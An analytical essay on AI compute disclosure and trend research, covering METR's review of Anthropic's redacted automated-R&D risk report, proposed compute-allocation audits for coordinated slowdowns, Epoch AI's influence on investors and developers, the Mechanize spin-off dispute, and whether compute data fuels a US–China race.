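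Anthropic's reason is still a serious one. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. A government would want that analysis to judge whether a shortage of chips or skilled researchers will slow AI progress in time, but a competitor could use it to decide what to buy and whom to hire. Publishing it for the sake of safety might therefore bring the capabilities METR was warning about sooner.

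Confidential access was valuable because it gave METR more precise figures than the public had. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just under twofold, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the private indicators.

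The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic used the factor of 2 to explain to the public where it stood. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have found this out.

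An independent inspector who reads the private data and publishes a verdict is therefore better than no inspector, and is a real alternative to full publication. The weakness in this case was that Anthropic chose whether to admit METR and kept control over what METR could publish. A developer that admitted no inspector had nothing to redact, so it avoided criticism for redactions.

Anthropic has not given legislators the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for it on 27 November. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

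Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same heading, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He conceded that Anthropic might have good reason to keep the material from competitors, but a committee can read a document without publishing it. His reply shows a gap in Anthropic's argument, because the risk of helping rivals is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a parliament. A leak is still possible, and the risk grows with the number of readers. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to demand the full report.

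A finished model's training compute is much less sensitive than the material in METR's report. It doesn't reveal the model's design or training data, and it reflects decisions the company made months earlier. A breakdown of compute by training stage would reveal more, because a competitor could copy the proportions. Anthropic's reasons for redacting an analysis of bottlenecks are therefore poor reasons for withholding a single total per model. Someone who accepts those reasons for the redaction can still support the law that Our World in Data's writers want.

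### Figures that rivals are supposed to read

If competitors are trying to slow down together, each needs to know what the others are doing, because a company that suspects its rivals of training in secret will sooner or later do the same. The usual worry about publication assumes instead that competitors will use whatever they learn to go faster.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, have designed a disclosure for this situation. Under their scheme a company would keep its chips but move them from developing better models to other work, above all serving customers. To show that it has done so:

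1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the time, the model or code involved and the person or program responsible.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sorts the jobs according to whether they could make its models more capable. AI does part of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an account of its methods and likely errors.
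4. An independent auditor verifies them.

In their illustration, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on improving its models. That includes 2% that nominally serves customers but produces material for training. Under a slowdown, the share spent on improving models falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

A share of a company's compute can fall while the amount of compute it represents rises. If a company cut a share from 66% to 20%, the amount would return to its old level once total compute had grown 3.3 times. Epoch estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute grows as fast, this would take Anthropic about 10 months and OpenAI about 13. Rivals would therefore have to watch the total as well as the percentages. They could use outside estimates of how many chips each developer has to do this.

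Outside estimates would also help against one of the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen, in which a company does the forbidden work on someone else's chips. Logs from the company's own hardware can't record that work, but a study of chip sales and data centres might at least show that a large amount of compute has no declared user.

Misclassification is their other main worry. A company could label an experiment as safety research when its real purpose is a better model. They suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from the supposedly harmless category, drawn at random in proportion to compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category is mislabelled, the chance that at least one bad project appears among the 30 is

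1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If 2% are mislabelled, the chance drops to 45%, and the reader still has to recognise the project from its description. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand someone determined to cheat. They think further auditing could keep the error at around 6% even under strong pressure.

They would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and then, as soon as possible, in financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability. A chief executive who has to sign such a statement will probably want the company's staff to check it first.

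Some of these figures are already public. In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of its own development: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as figures that would shift if companies agreed to slow down. That month OpenAI also published an account of how coding agents had changed its researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems develop inside the companies, not just hear about specific risks and incidents.

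Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that the two companies disagree about how to measure the pace of their progress and when to slow down. Developers could compare data on their progress privately, but Cotra says this is very difficult in practice between competitors, for social and legal reasons. In her experience, companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish.

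*Plan A*, from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, extends the principle to all AI research. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly and let each other see all of their research, including training code and experimental results. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this openness as the main mechanism of the deal, because each side could spot dangerous work and propose a ban. If two states hadn't agreed to restrain themselves, the same openness would give each the other's best methods.

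These proposals are a reason for companies to publish, but a weak reason to fund outside estimates, because satellite images can't show whether a chip is being used to serve customers or to train the next model. Only the company can report how its computing is split between the two, and confirming that figure takes an auditor with access.

### If public research had stopped in 2022

Suppose Epoch and everyone who does similar work had published nothing after 2022. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still know their own training compute exactly, and they could roughly estimate their rivals' compute from suppliers, new employees and data centre announcements. NVIDIA would know who bought its chips, and cloud companies would know who rented them. A large investor could ask to see a company's figures under a confidentiality agreement, and market research firms would sell estimates to anyone who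 could pay.

Negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when no company had to report anything to them. The European Commission would now be receiving reports on models above that threshold, but the people who choose a reporting threshold can't use the reports it will later produce. The negotiators could have asked the developers, who had an interest in the answer, or relied on an adviser's guess, which might have been enough for so rough a number.

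Everyone else would have had only Epoch's 2022 paper. Its trend implies 64-fold growth in three years, while Epoch's current estimate implies 125-fold. Extending the old trend to 2025 would have given a figure too low by a factor of about 2, which is less than the typical uncertainty about a single undisclosed model. But people relying on the paper would not have known they were so close, and a politician who wanted to believe that growth had stalled could have said so without expecting to be contradicted.

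The larger loss would have been the information that nobody could have extrapolated from 2022. Kumar and Manning could not have forecast how many models would pass the EU's threshold. The KIRA Center could not have told German officials that their country had less than 2% of the world's AI compute. Legislators who wanted to know whether export controls were working would have had to take the word of the agency that runs them, or of NVIDIA, which wants to sell more chips. People with neither a regulator's powers nor an investor's money would have lost the most.

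Epoch has continued its work, but almost none of the past year's leading models on Ritchie's timeline have a public estimate. Outside research was a good substitute for disclosure while developers published their parameter and token counts, or at least left enough evidence for a careful guess. Many now do neither, so a law requiring them to publish one compute figure per model would restore more of the public record than any increase in Epoch's budget.

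## What investors and AI companies take from the research

Investors and AI companies use the same research as governments. Anyone can put Epoch AI's free charts in a pitch, investment firms and AI developers pay Epoch for further work, and several former Epoch staff now sell training tools to those developers. Defenders of the research assume this help changes little. That seems right about the companies' decisions to scale up, but it's less clear for investors who have no inside source and must decide whom to believe.

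### Charts in investors' reports

BOND, the venture capital firm that charted training compute with Epoch's data, took much more than one figure. Meeker, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Trends*, the firm's 340-page survey of AI, present five slides in a row based on Epoch's numbers:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Multiplied each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of training data | 15 years | 260% | 3.6 |
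| Training compute | 15 years | 360% | 4.6 |
| Compute gains from better algorithms | 9 years | 200% | 3 |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 6 years | 150% | 2.5 |
| New models above 10^23 FLOP | 4 years | 167% | 2.7 |

The headings join the slides with the words "led to", as if each trend had caused the next. The trends can also be multiplied together. If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive each year, a developer's effective compute grows almost 14-fold a year. Investors can fund the growth in training compute by paying for chips, while the algorithmic gains depend on researchers.

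The last row would interest a regulator just as much, since the EU's threshold for general-purpose models is also 10^23 FLOP. Another slide uses Epoch's list of notable models, which BOND took from Stanford's AI Index.

Many investors will have seen these slides. Mary Meeker, the report's lead author, became known for her yearly surveys of the internet, and The AI Economy's *10 Charts That Define the AI Boom, According to Mary Meeker* describes entrepreneurs, investors and journalists poring over every chart she publishes. This is evidence that investors use the research, but it doesn't show that the research influences their decisions. Showing that would require a fund's record of raising its stake after a forecast changed, or a partner's account of deciding on a deal because of the data. No investor is known to have published either.

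The rest of BOND's report suggests that Epoch's charts were a small part of the case for investing. Meeker and colleagues took figures on app users from the data firm Sensor Tower, desktop use from YipitData, capital spending from Capital IQ and revenue estimates from the news site The Information. One of their charts puts the leading American AI company's 2024 revenue at $3.7 billion and its spending on compute at $5 billion. An investor considering buying shares in that company would care much more about those two numbers than about the growth of training compute since 2010. Six large American technology companies had also already made $212 billion of capital investments in 2024, the year before the report came out.

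### Essays built on the data

Epoch's figures also reach investors through essays. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extended trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AI might match human researchers within a few years. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund. Epoch also lists him as donating $200,000 in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark.

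For Aschenbrenner, Epoch's data may have added credibility more than information. He had worked at OpenAI and hardly needed the data to know that training runs were growing, but he couldn't have published what he knew from inside the company. Epoch's published figures let him make his argument with numbers outsiders could check. An investor who would have dismissed a former employee's word might accept a chart backed by a database.

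It's harder to tell whether the essays encouraged investment or regulation. Both describe rapid progress and warn of its dangers, so the same chart could lead one reader to buy chip shares and another to ask for regulation. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, still uses Epoch AI's data. Eli Lifland, a researcher there, told Epoch that the group had estimated how fast AI software was improving using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number. The group used the estimate in its next forecasting model.

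### What investors and companies would know anyway

Meta's technical paper on Llama 3 shows how much a company can learn on its own. Before training its largest model, Meta trained many small ones, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and measured which combination of model size and amount of data worked best at each compute budget. It then extrapolated to the budget for the final run, which was 3,800 times larger than that of the biggest experiment. The extrapolation gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion.

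Epoch's database can't replace experiments like these, because the models in it differ in data, design and age all at once. Epoch also didn't persuade the leading developers to scale up. They had noticed the overall trend themselves, and OpenAI published its own chart of rising training compute in 2018, before Epoch existed.

Investors vary more in what data they can get and how well they can judge it. The largest can ask a company for its own figures. Others can buy estimates from analysts, which mostly cover users, revenue and capital spending, and BOND's list of sources is a fair sample of them. But a pension fund or a power company may have plenty of money and no one on staff who can tell a good compute estimate from a bad one.

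Epoch's own account of its purpose makes it difficult to argue that such investors would have acted the same way without its work. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla writes that current data on AI trends are crucial for decisions "in investments, governance and elsewhere". He adds that by default a few people close to the technology hold most of the information, and everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. If the data are crucial to investment decisions, they must change some of those decisions.

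Suppose, for example, that a data centre builder asks a pension fund for $100 million and promises that frontier training compute will keep growing fivefold a year. The fund would invest if it expected at least threefold growth, but the builder has a reason to exaggerate, so the fund assumes growth of only 2.5 times a year and declines. The fund then finds Epoch's estimate that training compute for frontier language models has grown 4 to 6 times a year since 2020. Because Epoch has nothing to gain from the deal, the fund believes the estimate and invests $100 million that it would otherwise have withheld.

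The same estimate could also have stopped a deal. If the builder had promised tenfold growth and set a price that only growth above eightfold could justify, a fund that trusted Epoch would have declined. A neutral source brings investors' expectations closer to the truth, which increases total investment only if investors were too pessimistic before. Epoch's most cited paper, from 2022, lowered expectations because its estimate of the growth rate was far below OpenAI's estimate.

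Investors can also judge how much to trust a free figure. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* republishes Epoch's numbers and marks each one as reported by the developer or estimated by Epoch, so a fund's analyst can remove the estimates and check whether the trend still holds. Few buyers of a private market report could run the same check, and they couldn't debate the report with people who hadn't bought it.

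Some of Epoch's newer data are closer to what paid analysts sell. In October 2026, Stewart announced a dataset on how people use ChatGPT and studies of how Chinese AI companies make money, how fast the price of a given level of AI performance is falling, and how much OpenAI spends on AI coding internally. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Officials can use some of this. OpenAI's spending on AI coding, for example, is a clue to how much AI is speeding up AI research. But information about Chinese developers' business models is useful to their investors, not to a legislature choosing a compute threshold.

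If Epoch closed, other groups could fill part of the gap. An Epoch researcher has said that the work of METR, the AI Index, Artificial Analysis and several others overlaps substantially with Epoch's. But Stanford's AI Index takes its data on notable models from Epoch, so it would first have to build its own database. Sevilla writes that he knows of no other organisation in quite the same niche. The published figures therefore probably have some effect on investors, but a small one compared with the sums involved. The effect is likely largest where investors lacked only a credible number on chips, power or growth.

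### Paid work for investors and AI companies

Epoch AI names two investment firms among its clients. AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, bought consultations in 2025 and 2026. Sequoia Capital Global Equities commissioned research in 2025 on trends in scaling reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a grade for each attempt. Developers had begun to use it heavily for reasoning models. An investor would want to know how long they could keep scaling it up, because that affects demand for chips and the value of the companies that supply the tasks.

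Clients can get more than the public does. Sevilla describes data projects in which Epoch published the data it collected and also gave the client a short private report on what the data meant for the client's strategic questions and plans.

Epoch says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its clients. This makes a large counterfactual effect less likely, because a hedge fund that pays the market price for advice could have hired another adviser for the same money. Epoch contributes only the difference between its advice and the next best. For most questions about AI, the next best advice is probably decent, but it might be poor for a question like Sequoia's, on which little public research existed in 2025 and the companies kept their results private.

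#### *AI in 2030*

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, is the report that most directly helps people who want to build more. It extends the trends in compute, power and training data to the end of the decade and examines what might stop them. Epoch's summary says that each potential bottleneck can likely be overcome. The report then projects what the models could do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Epoch's overall view is that exponentially larger investments in AI can lead to large advances in performance.

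The conclusion that scaling can continue is welcome in a pitch to investors. DeepMind knew its own chip supply and power contracts better than Epoch did, so it either wanted a second opinion on the limits facing the whole industry or wanted the public to hear the case from an outsider. A second opinion could have changed DeepMind's own plans, while the public case affected other people's, since the conclusion is more persuasive from a nonprofit than from a company that needs the capital. Governments also have reason to use the report in their planning, because a ministry that expects a power shortage to halt AI by 2028 will be unprepared if scaling continues.

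#### A method in use at DeepMind

DeepMind also commissioned a joint paper with Epoch on comparing models that have taken different tests. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C. An analyst can use B to link the scales, jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. With enough overlaps, this method can place models from different years on one scale. Epoch later used it for its Capabilities Index.

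Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, told Epoch AI that the company uses this "Rosetta Stone" method to understand its internal models, and that this supports a wide variety of decisions. DeepMind was also extending the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, though Shah wasn't yet sure that the company would use the result. Of the survey responses Epoch printed, his most directly describes use in an organisation's decisions, and it comes from an AI developer. He doesn't say in it whether the decisions were about safety, products or further training. DeepMind co-wrote the paper, so it could presumably have developed something similar alone.

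#### FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and later a harder tier of 50 research-level problems. Mathematics professors and postgraduate researchers wrote them, and a panel of experts checked them. Developers value such problems because they show whether a change in training has improved a model's reasoning or only its performance on familiar questions. A problem is no longer a fair test once its solution is online, so developers need new ones, which are expensive. Epoch put 20 of the 50 in a private holdout set, the usual safeguard against a developer training on the test problems.

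Epoch has acknowledged that it handled the contract badly at first. It told contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. As of June 2025, OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems, and Epoch concedes that this reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch promised that in future it would tell all contributors about funders, keep ownership of new benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. OpenAI has remained a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on checking solutions to open problems.

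Without Epoch, OpenAI could have hired the mathematicians itself. The test would have been about as useful for training but much less useful for publicity, since few people would trust a company's score on its own test. OpenAI's exclusive access reduced the publicity advantage of using Epoch. FrontierMath reflects Epoch's choice of clients and is weak evidence on whether publishing compute figures is a good idea, since a group could maintain the database without writing tests for AI companies.

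Epoch AI would probably lose little money by refusing commissioned work. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, when it completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations. The 2025 donations with amounts published on its funding page add up to nearly $10 million. The two totals may be based on different accounting dates, but donors clearly pay for most of Epoch's work.

### Mechanize and its rivals

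In April 2025, three Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, announced a company called Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and was its associate director. According to Epoch, four of its staff left for the new company. In Mechanize's announcement, the founders said they aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy", and Besiroglu described the same aim in The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

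Mechanize sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI developers. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a company's code with a fault somewhere in it:

1. The developer puts its model into the environment and gives it a task, for example to find the fault and repair it.
2. The model works on the task much as an employee would, by reading files, changing code and running programs.
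3. The environment grades the result.
4. The developer's training software uses the grade to adjust the model, so that approaches that worked become more likely next time.

Mechanize doesn't train models itself. It started with software engineering, and its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work.

This is much closer to building AI than charting it is. A better environment makes a model more capable directly, with no investor or essay in between. So the question is what AI developers would have done if the founders had stayed at Epoch, and the size of the market gives part of the answer:

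| Company | Money raised in 2026 | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | $43 million | March |
| Mechanize | $9.1 million | April |
| Bespoke Labs | $40 million | July |
| Plato | $16 million | October |

The figure for Mechanize comes from Distill Intelligence's company-news tracker, *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which gives a valuation of $500 million. The figures for its three rivals come from Fortune (2026) on Deeptune, Dina (2026) in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, and Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. All three rivals build environments in which AI agents practise, and together they raised almost 11 times as much as Mechanize did in its April round.

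An even larger company sells the same kind of product. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Mercor, which was buying Deeptune, had reached annual recurring revenue of $2 billion in June. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed that Mercor already led the market for these environments and that every one of the seven largest American technology companies except Tesla was a customer. (Mercor has other products, so the $2 billion isn't all from environments.)

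Investors' stated reasons had little to do with anyone's former employer. Mascorro and Casado (2026) explain in *Investing in Deeptune* that models now use tools and run code, and that the limiting factors now include the environments in which models practise as well as pre-training data. Anyone who followed the field could have reached that view. According to Distill Intelligence, Marco Mascorro also invested in Mechanize five weeks later.

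Two things weaken the argument that rivals would have replaced Mechanize. These funding rounds came about a year or more after Mechanize started, so some of the rivals may have copied it, and investors may have liked the idea better because Mechanize had made the case for it. Quality may also vary between suppliers. One of Mechanize's essays is titled *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, and if that is right, a developer that had to use another supplier would have got less from the same chips. The founders' departure most likely gave some developers good environments a little sooner. It is unlikely to have caused a large permanent increase in what AI can do, because so many others were selling the same thing.

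It is also unclear how much of this is due to Epoch. Mechanize's founders gained reputations and contacts there, and perhaps a better idea of where AI was heading than most people who start companies. But they could have joined an AI developer or started a company without working at Epoch first. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch, left to set up Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and works on AI safety. An assessment that includes Mechanize among the harmful effects of trend research should also include Apollo among the good ones.

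### The dispute over Mechanize

Many people who work on AI safety or donate to it had thought, with reason, that Epoch was part of the same effort. Epoch had raised money in their community in early 2023 and was still recruiting there at the end of 2024. Mechanize made some of them angry. When its founders announced the company, Epoch shared the news and wished them luck, which some critics saw as an endorsement.

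#### Trust as a shared resource

Chris Leong, one of the critics, called the founding of Mechanize a "burning of the commons", meaning that its founders had used up shared trust. A forecasting group does better work if its staff disagree about AI risk, because they can correct each other's biases, and it learns more if outside researchers talk to it freely. Leong argued that both depend on restraint by the staff who worry least about the risk, because if they use what they learn to profit from speeding up AI, outsiders will share less and donors will avoid any group with a mix of opinions.

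A related worry was that financial incentives could tilt the field's opinions over time, even if everyone in it is honest. An optimist about AI can leave a research group for a valuable stake in a company. Few pessimists have a comparable offer, and an optimist who takes the stake will lose money by becoming a pessimist later.

Neither argument depends on Mechanize having any effect on AI progress. Epoch would have lost the same trust even if rivals would have sold the same environments to the same developers. Most other charges against Epoch fail in that case, but Leong's complaint can be rebutted only with evidence that people still trust the group. Leong himself provided some when he said that Epoch remained his first source in many cases, even while suggesting that donors support a competitor.

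#### Donors' money

Another critic made the more serious accusation that the founders had accepted money meant for AI safety and were using the results for the opposite purpose. The critic first said the donors wanted to slow AI down, but after Leong objected, revised this to say they wanted to understand AI trends to make AI safer.

The record of Epoch's first large grant supports part of the charge. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the $1.96 million grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the foundation (now called Coefficient Giving) clearly saw the work as a response to those risks. But it gave the money as general support for a research organisation, so what Epoch owed in return was research, which it delivered.

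Barnett denied the accusation. He said that Mechanize had separate funding, that as far as he knew the grant that paid him had no condition about slowing AI down, and that the company didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. Leong welcomed this but thought that "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use. Epoch's policy is that it may negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there. Barnett also thought it absurd that a former employee should be bound for life by the views of an old employer's donors.

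One participant who was inclined to think Barnett had done nothing wrong still thought he had answered too weak a version of the accusation. A lawyer who trains for years at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company breaks no contract, but the charity's supporters have reason to feel used. Many governments make officials wait before taking certain private jobs, partly because the appearance of a conflict does damage even when no conflict exists. Someone can think it would have been decent to wait a year or two without believing in a lifelong duty.

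The strength of the comparison depends on whether Epoch resembles the environmental charity, which opposes the timber company. Epoch's defenders said that it had never taken a position on AI safety and existed to find out what was happening. Sevilla said that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and had tried to be open about that change. He now supports faster development on balance, partly so that people close to him can benefit in time, but he stressed that his staff hold a range of views.

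So the donors got what they had paid for, although Epoch's director had changed his mind. A donor who gave in 2022 because Epoch's founders worried about AI risk can reasonably feel let down. But the donors' money would have been turned against their aims only if Mechanize were using something they had funded.

#### Hiring by belief

Some critics concluded that research groups should examine applicants' values more closely. Others replied that this would ruin the forecasts, because a group that employs only people who think powerful AI is near and dangerous will keep reaching that conclusion. They noted that one of Mechanize's founders put human-level AI 30 to 40 years away, and argued that forecasting groups need this kind of dissent.

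Leong said he had not asked for uniform beliefs. A group could hire people with any view of when AI will arrive and still expect them not to start certain kinds of company afterwards, just as newspapers employ reporters of different politics and forbid all of them to take bribes. His opponents doubted this would work. They argued that few people would sign a contract agreeing to this, courts might not enforce it, and a social rule strong enough to replace it would put off anyone who thinks faster AI is good, leaving the group with the same narrow staff.

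The opponents are right about forecasts of dates, which depend heavily on judgement. The worry is much smaller for most of Epoch's compute data, because an analyst who multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran gets the same answer whether or not the result is frightening. A donor who cared mainly about the public database could accept Leong's rule with little loss of accuracy, though it might shrink the pool of good applicants.

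### Neutrality and money since the dispute

Sevilla published his statement of Epoch's position that June, two months after Mechanize's announcement. He wrote that Epoch AI is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for society, and that its staff are split. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. He accepted that some of its work, including FrontierMath and its studies of scaling laws and bottlenecks, may advance the technology. He also wrote that Epoch was not a company incubator, although he found it natural that staff sometimes left to start organisations.

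Under this rule, spillover isn't a reason to reject a project. A study of bottlenecks qualifies if it informs the public, however much it also helps a developer decide what to buy. The rule is consistent, but it leaves nobody at Epoch responsible for asking whether a particular publication does more harm than good. A group more worried about acceleration could publish the same compute totals but withhold, for example, the most detailed advice on getting around a power shortage.

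Epoch's neutrality also increases the influence of its research on both governments and investors. Because Epoch isn't campaigning for anything, officials from rival camps can use its figures and a sceptical investment committee can believe them. A campaign group for slower AI would have had less influence on investors, and probably less on governments too.

Epoch AI also has a financial interest in AI's growth. It invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, and says any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, but it means that an organisation whose estimates of chip demand appear in investors' reports owns semiconductor shares itself. Epoch discloses the holdings but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the conflict is trivial.

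Leong had predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money. Its largest donor has since become much more generous:

| Period | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to March 2025 | $13.3 million |
| April 2025, the month of Mechanize's announcement | $8.5 million |
| March to October 2026 | $26.1 million |

The last row includes $2.7 million for tracking data centres and, in October 2026, $22.7 million in general support, which is nearly half of everything Coefficient has given Epoch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $646,000 in two grants during 2026. After a year and a half to consider the matter, Coefficient evidently does not think Epoch misused its money. But Coefficient relies on Epoch's estimates for its own grant-making, so its continued support is better evidence that it finds the research useful than that the spillover is harmless.

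If Epoch keeps spending $5 million a year, as it did in 2025, the October grant alone would fund it for four and a half years. If its spending keeps growing by 70% a year, as it did in 2025, the grant would cover all of 2027 and about a third of 2028. Either way, Epoch can afford to turn down AI companies and investors for now. But it has reasons besides fees to accept them. It prefers partners who make important decisions about AI and says that they help it see which questions are urgent. A donor who wants Epoch to publish its figures without taking private contracts would have to make that a condition of the grant.

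## The objection that compute data mainly helps rivals race

Investors can use a compute estimate to decide where to put their money. A rival company or government can use the same estimate to decide how hard to race, and the racing objection holds that this is the main effect of publishing it. The objection combines three claims:

- The figures show who leads, how large the gap is and what closing it would cost.
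- Rivals who learn this spend more or take less care.
- Governments use the figures more to urge a race than to restrain one.

The claim about the gap is easy to check with free data and simple arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger provides 81,000 H100-equivalents for $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 each. The largest cluster, Colossus 2, has roughly 1.2 million. At Horinger's price, Huawei could match it for about another $88 billion.

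It's less clear that Huawei gains much from the calculation. It knows its own costs, and because it is short of memory, it couldn't get the missing computing power at that price. Compute is also an unreliable guide to who leads. The United States has several times as much compute as China but a much smaller lead in model quality. Estimates for American companies are often too rough to rank them. If Epoch puts one developer's largest run at 3 × 10^26 FLOP and another's at 5 × 10^26, each to within a factor of 3, either run could be the larger.

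Companies respond to news about each other. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment because it thought the evidence could accelerate other developers, though that evidence went far beyond compute totals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This supports the claim that rivals speed up when they fear falling behind, but it also suggests that they don't need a public database to learn of each other's progress.

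### Calls to race and the figures behind them

The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of a report critical of the large AI companies, argues that talk of an arms race with China wins American AI firms government support and protects them from regulation. Industry groups invoked the race to oppose a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. AI Now says the race has more recently been used to justify direct investment, subsidies and export controls.

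AI Now blames companies and officials for this, not compute databases, and traces the argument back to the mid-2010s, before Epoch existed. Fear of a foreign rival goes back further in AI policy. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of anxiety about Japan.

Recent calls to race don't depend on compute estimates either. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects several of them. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and OpenAI has argued that restrictions on the use of copyrighted material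 would hurt US chances against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds President Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals.

Governments can compare themselves more easily by investment than by compute. In early 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories" with 100,000 chips each, France announced around €110 billion in investment pledges, and OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion venture called Stargate. A minister who wants to show that Europe is behind can quote those sums without understanding how compute is measured.

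Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is one good example of a call to race that used Epoch's data. He concluded from his forecast of rapid progress that the United States had to stay ahead of China because "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the essays have reportedly been influential in US policy circles. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to stay ahead so that it could use some of its lead time to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues object that the current administration has shown little interest in using it that way.

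In its study of German data centres, the KIRA Center also used Epoch's comparisons to argue for building more of them. But Germany was trying less to reach AGI first than to avoid depending on others, and the government doesn't seem to have based its target on KIRA's figures.

Defenders of trend research cite the Framework for AI Diffusion, whose design depended on trend data, but it is also their most awkward example. The framework was an attempt to keep the infrastructure for frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as having two priorities: a state avoids anything that would slow its own development, and it tries to slow its competitors'. Export controls serve the second priority, so someone who counts the framework as a success for governance should accept that it was also a form of racing.

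Officials have also used compute data to support restraint, as when the European Commission used examples of real training runs to set its lower threshold. But too few cases are documented on either side to show whether governments use the data mainly to urge a race, and most calls to race would have sounded the same without it.

### Whether states are racing

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are in a race to superintelligence. They don't see the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't publicly talk or act as if it is trying to get there first. The US government doesn't consistently act as if it is racing either, since a government set on winning would hardly have allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a Chinese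 race for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

This evidence is limited because a secret programme would look much the same from outside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also define racing narrowly. In their definition, a state is racing only if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others, so a country that spends enormous sums on AI for economic growth doesn't count.

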